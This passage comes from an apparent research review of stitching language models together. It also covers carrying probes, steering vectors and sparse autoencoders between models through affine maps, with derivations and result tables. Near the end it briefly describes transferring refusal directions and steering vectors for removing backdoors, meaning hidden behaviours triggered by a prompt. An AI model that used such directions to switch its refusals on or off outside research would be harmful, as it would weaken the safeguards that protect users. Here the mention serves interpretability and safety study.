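| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.93 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Apertus-8B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 3.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.18 |

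The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. Mistral-Nemo works as a sender to Qwen2.5-14B but fails as its receiver, although the tokenizer overlap is the same in both directions. Apertus-8B has practically the same tokenizer as Mistral-Nemo, yet it works as a receiver from a Qwen model. Something else about the receiver must matter too, even though the receiver contributes only its output matrix.

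Small senders failed even with a perfect tokenizer match. Gorbett and Jana again attribute this to the sender's limited capacity, but Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.0 on its own and lost most of that when stitched. The fitting method may be partly responsible, because least squares trains the map to reproduce the final vectors of a much better model, whose predictions the small sender can't match. Training on the next-token loss would let the map use the information in the small sender's vectors, but they didn't try this.

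### Maps fitted on unrelated text

Gorbett and Jana tested maps fitted on unrelated data, as Mai and colleagues did with satellite pictures. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained a classifier on the receiver's vectors and then used it to classify the sender's mapped vectors, much as Maiorca and colleagues had done with text encoders.

With Qwen's embedding model as the sender and OpenAI's as the receiver, the source of the fitting text made a large difference:

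| Task | Guessing | Receiver alone | Map fitted on the task's texts | Map fitted on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC questions | 17% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 58.4% |
| DBpedia entries | 7% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 66.7% |
| AG News articles | 25% | 92.6% | 91.9% | 79.7% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. The last column only partly supports this. All three scores are far above guessing, so a general relation exists, but on TREC the map loses nearly half of the improvement over guessing. A map fitted on encyclopedia articles and film reviews may be inaccurate for TREC's short questions, which could lie in a different region of the space.

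### Why final states can match without shared computation

Two models that make the same predictions can have linearly related final states even if they compute them in completely different ways. Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be their final vectors for a text $x$, after normalization, and $w^A_y$ and $w^B_y$ the rows of their output matrices for token $y$. If both models give every token the same probability, the logarithms are also equal:

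$$
w^A_y\cdot h_A(x)-\ln Z_A(x)=w^B_y\cdot h_B(x)-\ln Z_B(x)
$$

where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ make each model's probabilities add up to 1. They don't depend on $y$, so subtracting the average over all tokens from each side removes them. Let $\widetilde W$ be the output matrix after subtracting the average row from every row. Then

$$
\widetilde W_A\,h_A(x)=\widetilde W_B\,h_B(x)
$$

If the columns of $\widetilde W_B$ are linearly independent, the pseudoinverse gives

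$$
h_B(x)=\widetilde W_B^{\dagger}\,\widetilde W_A\,h_A(x)
$$

The matrix that multiplies $h_A(x)$ is the same for every text, so a single linear map takes one model's final states to the other's.

The derivation does not depend on how either model produces its final vector. Model B could be an enormous table that lists a vector for every possible text. If the table gave the same probabilities as A, a linear map would join the two perfectly, even though looking up an entry is nothing like A's computation.

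*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved a more general version that also covers BERT and some image models. The proof takes differences between pairs of outputs instead of subtracting an average. These differences must span the whole space, which requires at least one more possible output than there are dimensions. A language model with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions has more than enough outputs, but a ten-class image classifier with 512 dimensions has too few. The paper also reports that networks trained on finite data come closer to a linear relation with more data, more capacity and longer training.

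Their theorem assumes that both models have the same width. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed this assumption and the requirement that the outputs span the space. The linear relation then holds only between the parts of the final vectors that affect the predictions, and these parts have the same number of dimensions in both models. For example, if Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B made identical predictions, at least 512 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have no effect on those predictions, because Qwen has only 3,584. The theorem does not cover how the models use the remaining dimensions.

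Real models only approximate each other's predictions, and the derivation is sensitive to differences that barely affect the loss. Suppose one model gives an unlikely token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. Their losses on ordinary text will be almost the same, but the log probabilities differ by 6.9, and every token in the vocabulary counts equally in $\widetilde W$. Two good models may therefore have final states that a linear map matches only roughly.

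The derivation also needs a shared vocabulary, because it compares the two models' scores token by token. This may be why tokenizer overlap matters so much in free text. On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, Qwen's vectors worked with Gemma's output matrix even though their vocabularies overlap poorly.

### The disagreement over middle layers

Gorbett and Jana tested whether stitching also works at earlier layers, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and the same kind of MMLU test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

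| Join | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter of the way through | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 0 | 0 |
| One block before the end | 67 | 0 |
| After the last block | 70 | 58 |

They conclude that models are compatible only in the last one or two layers and that this compatibility is not evidence of shared reasoning. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who stitched GPT-2 models near the middle with an increase in loss of about 0.3.

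Several differences between the studies could contribute to their different results. Chen and colleagues used models from one family, with the same tokenizer and training data, and measured the loss on existing text. Gorbett and Jana's models came from different companies and had to generate answers. They scored 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they produced fragments of rare words instead of answer letters. The fitting objective is a less likely cause, since both groups matched the receiver's activations.

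Model family can't be the main reason if Baek and colleagues are right, because they stitched Mistral to Llama well before the final layer. However, they trained their stitching layer on the next-token loss, which made the test more lenient.

A more basic difference, and probably the most important one, is what happened after the join. Chen and colleagues ran the receiver's remaining blocks. Gorbett and Jana describe generating the answers "through the target LM head", meaning the receiver's output matrix, and mention no later blocks. If they skipped those blocks, the output matrix got a vector from halfway through the computation, and even Llama's own vector from layer 16 of 32 might produce nonsense that way.

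The drop from 58% to 0% when Llama's vectors enter Qwen one block earlier could have the same cause if Qwen's last block changes the stream a lot. Gorbett and Jana instead suggest that mapping into Qwen's smaller space loses information. Passing the outputs of the receiver's own middle layers through its output matrix, or running the remaining blocks, would distinguish the two explanations.

They argue that the fit isn't the problem because its residual was around $10^{-12}$ at every depth. A linear map with 3,585 parameters per output coordinate can't fit 1.55 million token pairs that closely unless the two models are related almost exactly linearly. If they were, running the remaining blocks would reproduce the receiver's behaviour almost perfectly. The residual more likely measures how precisely the computer solved the least-squares equations. For another pair of models, the same paper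 reports training losses of about 1.5.

The derivation supports half of their conclusion, because final states can match without shared computation. But their experiment doesn't establish the other half, that middle layers are incompatible.

### Stitches with further training

Some projects stitch language models to build something useful, and they train more than a small map between the models. *KLAS* mainly combined vision networks, but it also joined early blocks of Llama-3.2-1B to later blocks of Llama-3.2-3B. To choose where to join them, it trained a linear probe on each block to predict the next token, then looked for pairs of blocks, one from each model, whose probes made similar predictions.

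The resulting models were trained for ten epochs on 60% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and tested on the rest. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Method for choosing the join | Size of stitched model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 1.6 billion parameters | 0.576 |
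| *KLAS* | 1.4 billion | 0.593 |
| Number of layers | 2.7 billion | 0.631 |
| *KLAS* | 2.6 billion | 0.645 |

The comparison suggests that similar predictions are a good guide to where to join two models, but it provides little evidence about whether the original representations were interchangeable. The paper doesn't specify which weights changed during the ten epochs, and in an image experiment in the same paper the whole vision backbone changed. It also reports no scores for the intact Llama models, with or without the same training.

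*Look Ahead Text Understanding and LLM Stitching* (2024) also combines translating between representations with learning the task. It maps GPT's output into BERT's space through two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, and trains jointly on matching BERT's representations and on the classification task. Users can also fine-tune part or all of the network.

### Stitching through the cache

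*BridgeKV* (2026) applies stitching to the attention cache instead of the residual stream. As a language model reads a prompt, each attention layer computes two vectors per token, a key and a value, and caches them for use in processing later tokens. In this system, Llama-3.1-8B reads the prompt, a stitching layer translates its cache, and Llama-3.2-1B writes the answer.

The comparison of stitching layers used questions about stories from the NarrativeQA dataset. Answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer.

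| Stitching layer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 63.37 |
| Convolutional | 63.86 |
| Linear | 64.38 |
| Small nonlinear network | 64.83 |
| Linear with a nonlinear correction | 66.99 |

Replacing the linear map with a nonlinear network gained less than half a point, while adding a nonlinear correction to the linear map gained 2.6 points. Most of the translation between these two Llama models therefore seems to be linear, though these results don't show how much of the answer's quality comes from the translated cache.

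### From images to language

The sender can also be an image network. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo and colleagues trained a single linear layer on captioned pictures to turn an image network's output into vectors that a language model could take as input, as if they were tokens. Both networks stayed frozen. The language model could then describe new pictures.

They compared three image networks, one trained without language, one with category labels and one with full captions. All three conveyed visual properties such as an animal's size about equally well. The networks trained with labels or captions were better at conveying exactly what the animal was, and did better on standard tests of captioning and answering questions about pictures.

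Captions contain too much detail for class clusters alone to explain these results. But the language model also draws on patterns in human writing. If the linear layer passes on only "dog" and "beach", the model can still add a plausible ball or some waves. Accurate details of this kind in captions of unusual pictures would be better evidence of a detailed match than fluent descriptions of common scenes.

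### Controls and model sizes

Experiments on language models have used few of the controls developed for image networks. None of the stitches between two language models described here was compared with a stitch from an untrained sender. That comparison would show how much of the result comes from the stitching layer and the current token, which the residual stream carries from the start.

In a smaller, related experiment, Baek and colleagues took Llama-3.1-70B's activations for the names of Kennedy family members, reduced them to ten dimensions, and fed them through a nearly affine map into a small network that had learned the family tree. The activations did better than random vectors. This is evidence that Llama represents the family relations in a usable form, but the experiment doesn't test one language model's layers in another.

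Work on stitching language models also has no equivalent of Mai and colleagues' self-stitched control, which matters most for layers trained on the next-token loss. Chen and colleagues' round trips come closest, but they test only whether two maps undo each other.

Invariance-aware stitching would be harder to apply to language models, because it needs inputs that can change gradually, as pixels can. Text is made of discrete tokens. An experimenter could optimise the input vectors instead, but the result might not correspond to any text.

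The models are also fairly small. The stitches that ran the receiver's later blocks used models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Gorbett and Jana included receivers with up to about 30 billion, but their largest sender had 14 billion, and no receiver above 14 billion produced good text. Most of the senders they paired with those larger receivers were very small or had a poorly matching tokenizer, so the failures don't show that stitching stops working at that size.

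## Moving probes, steering vectors and sparse features between language models

The affine map between two language models can also transfer probes, steering vectors and sparse features from one model to the other. If both models represent a feature the same way up to an affine map, a detector for that feature built in one model should still work in the other once it is mapped across. Such transfers test named features one at a time, whereas the next-token loss averages over everything a model predicts.

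Researchers have moved three kinds of tool between language models. A linear probe scores a vector in the residual stream by a weighted sum of its coordinates, for example to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Experimenters add a steering vector to the residual stream to change what the model writes, such as the language of its answers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands, in the hope that each direction stands for a recognisable feature.

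### Carrying directions through an affine map

Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of models A and B for the same token, and write the two maps between them as

$$
T_\uparrow(a)=W_\uparrow a+c_\uparrow,\qquad T_\downarrow(b)=W_\downarrow b+c_\downarrow
$$

A steering vector $v$ built in A is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels:

$$
T_\uparrow(a+v)-T_\uparrow(a)=W_\uparrow v
$$

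A probe built in A computes the score $u\cdot a+\beta$. To use it on B, one sends B's vector down to A and scores it there:

$$
u\cdot T_\downarrow(b)+\beta=(W_\downarrow^{\top}u)\cdot b+(u\cdot c_\downarrow+\beta)
$$

This is also a linear probe, but on B, with direction $W_\downarrow^{\top}u$ and a shifted threshold. So moving a probe from A to B uses the transpose of the map from B to A, whereas moving a steering vector uses the map from A to B.

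A sparse autoencoder needs both maps. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, $f=\sigma(Ea+e)$, where $\sigma$ sets most features to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $Gf+g$. Sending B's vector down, through the autoencoder and back up gives

$$
f=\sigma\bigl(EW_\downarrow b+Ec_\downarrow+e\bigr),\qquad \hat b=W_\uparrow G f+W_\uparrow g+c_\uparrow
$$

which has the form of a sparse autoencoder on B.

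For example, suppose that A uses its first coordinate for language (+1 for French, −1 for English) and its second for formality, and that B's vectors are related to A's by

$$
b=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}a+\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
a=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}b+\begin{pmatrix}-2.5\\2.5\end{pmatrix}
$$

In A, the vector (1, 0) both steers towards French and detects it. In B, the steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 0) with a constant of −2.5. A French text with $a=(1,\,0.4)$ has $b=(7,\,1.4)$ in B, and the carried probe gives 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, the same score as in A. Using the probe's rule to carry the steering vector would give (0.5, 0) instead of (2, 1). Adding (0.5, 0) to B's vector has the same effect as adding (0.25, −0.25) to A's, so it makes the text less formal as well as more French. If the map were a rotation and the reverse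 map its inverse, both rules would give the same vector.

### Sparse autoencoders between model sizes

Chen and colleagues transferred sparse autoencoders from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. The table compares each original autoencoder, tested on the small model, with its transferred version, tested on the large model without further training. Added loss is the increase in next-token loss when the autoencoder's output replaces the real activation.

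| Models | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, carried | Added loss, original | Added loss, carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 Small to Medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred autoencoders do better than random ones but are too inaccurate to use as they are. Chen and colleagues partly blame the difference in width, since an autoencoder from GPT-2 Small can detect and write features in at most 768 of GPT-2 Medium's 1,024 dimensions. But the width difference can't explain much of the added loss, because mapping Medium's activations into Small's dimensions and back, without an autoencoder, raised Medium's loss by only 0.04.

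Most of the damage must therefore come from applying the autoencoder to mapped vectors, which may differ from those it was trained to reconstruct. The maps' training could contribute to this because it favors accurate round trips. The map from Medium to Small may store some of Medium's information in small variations that never occur in Small's own vectors and that the autoencoder discards.

The carried autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. An autoencoder that started from the carried weights needed 30 to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights to explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M's activations. This figure includes the computation for fitting the maps, about 1% of a full training run, but not for training the small model's autoencoder. For small autoencoders, fitting the maps took more computation than the carried weights saved.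 The fitted trends also suggest that the advantage shrinks as training continues, though Chen and colleagues call these fits approximate.

Features that started from transferred weights also changed direction less during training, which suggests that the map had put many of them near their final directions. But the only baseline was random weights. A second baseline, starting from random directions within the part of the space that the large model uses, would show how much of the saving depends on matching individual features.

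### Structural and semantic features

Chen and colleagues also asked which features still work after the transfer. They had a language model rewrite each sentence in a set five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content words. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version, and as semantic otherwise. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list is structural, and a feature for food is semantic.

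For each feature, Chen and colleagues multiplied its activation by its direct contribution to the score of the correct next token, then correlated these products between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings and keep the structural part much the same.

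The fitting method offers another explanation, which they also raise. Structural features are active more often and so account for more of the variance, which means a map fitted to minimise squared error tends to preserve them better. A rare semantic feature could exist in both models and still be lost because it barely affects the fit. Maps that give rare features more weight would help to separate the two explanations.

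Chen and colleagues also mapped a few features with known functions from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. Two of them wrote large vectors in Small in directions that the output matrix almost ignores, and they still did so in Medium. Another feature switches off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text. In Medium, it switched off one head in this way but had the opposite effect on another, so the map only partly preserved its function.

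### Probes and steering vectors within a family

Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M's residual stream for eight binary classification tasks. When they mapped Pythia-160M's activations into Pythia-70M's space, these probes were about as accurate on average as probes trained on Pythia-160M. Probes that used only 1 to 50 features of a transferred autoencoder were more accurate than probes on random features for most tasks, but did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same features almost closed the gap, so the features did contain the necessary information.

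*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for sentiment. A probe trained on Pythia-70M and moved to Pythia-160M reached 98.5% of the score of a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. The corresponding figure for Pythia-410M was 98.9%. Fitting the alignment took 2,000 unlabeled texts.

Chen and colleagues tried to steer Gemma-2 models to answer English prompts in another language. The steering vector was a model's average activation on text in that language minus its average activation on English text. The table gives the percentage of 163 answers that were in the intended language, for some of the 20 languages tested. Without steering, the percentage was never above 1%.

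| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The German vector worked almost perfectly in both directions, even though stitching 2B into 9B had produced the largest penalty of the six stitches. A stitch can therefore have a high overall loss and still match particular features accurately.

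The 9B model's own vectors are an unreliable baseline. They failed for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, even though vectors transferred from the smaller model produced each of these languages more than half the time. Since the 9B model can evidently be steered towards these languages, its own vectors were probably computed or scaled incorrectly.

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the mostly English collection used to fit the maps. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which never appear in OpenWebText. Both results suggest that a map is least reliable for the kinds of text it was not fitted on.

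### Dependence on the text used for fitting

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this directly on 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they fitted a linear map plus a constant on unlabelled prompts. They used it to transfer a sentiment probe, a tool for scoring candidate answers to multiple-choice questions from the ARC and TruthfulQA datasets, and a refusal direction, which makes a model decline requests when added to its residual stream.

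They measured recovery, the carried tool's effect as a share of the effect of the receiver's own tool:

$$
R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0}
$$

where $E_0$ is the result with no tool. The table gives average recovery in per cent, except in the last column, which gives accuracy. The receivers' own sentiment probes were 89.5% accurate, and guessing would give 50%.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
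|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| The same, plus prompts from the task | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| School mathematics problems only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary questions, carrying a random direction | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |

The map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, even though the ordinary questions it was trained on included 600 from ARC. It was trained on questions alone, while the tool scores a question followed by a candidate answer.

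Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by how they fitted the map. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Along a direction in which the fitting activations have a total squared variation of $s^2$, the penalty multiplies the correct output by

$$
\frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}
$$

Suppose the two models are identical, a tool points along (1, 1), and $\lambda=1$. If $s^2$ is 99 for the first coordinate and 0.01 for the second, the carried tool is about (0.99, 0.01). It has lost almost all of its second coordinate and points 44° away from the correct direction. Adding prompts that vary along the second coordinate fixes this.

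They define a coverage score as the tool's length after this shrinkage divided by its original length, which is 0.70 in the example. Computing the score requires no data from the receiver. The refusal direction recovered 99% of the effect on average in runs with a coverage of at least 0.95, and 4% in runs with a coverage below 0.8.

The highest recovery figures are not the best evidence that two models share a feature. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A map fitted on both groups of prompts will send each group's average close to the same group's average in the other model, so it will also send one model's refusal direction close to the other's. As with class clusters in image networks, this could happen with any two models that separate the groups, even if they use different cues. The map is fitted without labels,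 but the pairing of prompts already determines which cluster in one model corresponds to which in the other.

This objection applies less to the 54% recovered by a map fitted on ordinary questions, and less to the result on ARC, where correct and incorrect answers don't form obvious clusters. Armstrong and colleagues also computed the direction of greatest variation among the candidate answers to 200 ARC questions in the receiver itself. Using that direction did worse than using no tool, while the direction carried over from the other model recovered 88%.

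### Probes and steering vectors across families

Chen and colleagues tested probes on Pythia models and steering on Gemma models, so their results don't show which kind of tool transfers better. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred both kinds between the same three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps fitted on neutral text. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on each of the six ordered pairs of models, which gave 12 comparisons.

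Probes moved from another model kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Moved steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because the receivers' own probes were almost perfect and losses look smaller near a measure's ceiling. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79% and were still ahead in nine comparisons. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive, and they present the difference as a tendency in these three models.

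This kind of gap can arise because a probe can use anything that correlates with the concept, while a steering vector works only if the receiving model's later blocks respond to it. Within each model, the direction that detected truthfulness best had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between the class averages.

### Non-linear maps and rotations

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used both affine and non-linear maps in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the paper fitted the maps on each task's own data and moved steering vectors for refusal and backdoor removal between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off.

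A non-linear map that does better than an affine one in such a test may have found a relation that no affine map can express, or it may have used its extra capacity to learn the task. Fitting both maps on general text gives them less opportunity to learn the task. Armstrong and colleagues did this with kernel regression, a flexible non-linear method, and found little improvement over the affine map. Recovery for refusal was 54% with either map. The non-linear map recovered more on ARC (27% against 16%) but slightly less on TruthfulQA and sentiment. In these models, the text used for fitting mattered far more than the capacity of the map.

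Much of the transfer still works when the map is restricted to a rotation, which is less flexible than a general linear map. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) estimated, for each word, the direction in the residual stream that most increases a model's tendency to write that word. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. For 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they compared how the mapped direction and the receiving model's own direction changed the probabilities of about 2,500 other words. At middle depth, the rank correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.78 with a rotation and 0.85 with the best linear map. When they shuffled the words before fitting, the correlation was zero or below.

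Unlike a general linear map, a rotation can't amplify a weak signal, so its success is stronger evidence of a match. But mapping only the rows of the output matrices, without using the blocks, already gave 0.68, so a good part of the agreement may come from relations between words that those matrices contain.

Other studies found that rotations work well. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), rotated steering vectors were 5.6 points less effective than native ones but did better than vectors transferred by linear regression. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used translated sentences to fit rotations between an English model and separately trained models of five other languages. Transferring facts about countries' capitals with these rotations succeeded 66 to 85% of the time, compared with 76 to 98% for the same intervention within one model. The rotations between English and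 German also worked for six other kinds of fact without refitting. Since each model was trained on a different language, shared training text is unlikely to explain these results.

### Controls for carried tools

A steering vector carried from one model to another needs to be compared with random vectors of the same length, because adding a large vector in almost any direction can change what a model writes. Armstrong and colleagues cite an experiment by Syed (2026) in which a carried direction changed the receiver's behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. In Armstrong and colleagues' own tests, random directions, including some carried through the map, recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect when added to the residual stream. Chen and colleagues compared their language vectors only with the receiver's own vectors and with no steering. The lack of random vectors matters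 little in that experiment, since a random vector is very unlikely to make a model answer in German.

A transferred probe is best compared with one trained from scratch on the receiving model, which gives a realistic upper limit. Chen and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker all include this comparison. Armstrong and colleagues also found that, with only ten reviews from the receiving model, a transferred sentiment probe was about 9 points more accurate than one trained on the same ten reviews with labels.

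Using an untrained sender would show how much a tool depends on the words in the text. A probe trained on such a model could learn to recognise words such as "awful" and might transfer to a trained model. None of the experiments by Chen and colleagues or Armstrong and colleagues described here includes this control. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the activations of trained and randomly initialised models and found that those of the trained models were more alike, but this comparison did not involve moving tools between models. Murphy and Brostow replaced the blocks of ten language models with random ones and kept the trained output matrices. The CKA between the models' word directions fell from 0.78 to 0.57, so more than two thirds of the score remained without trained blocks.
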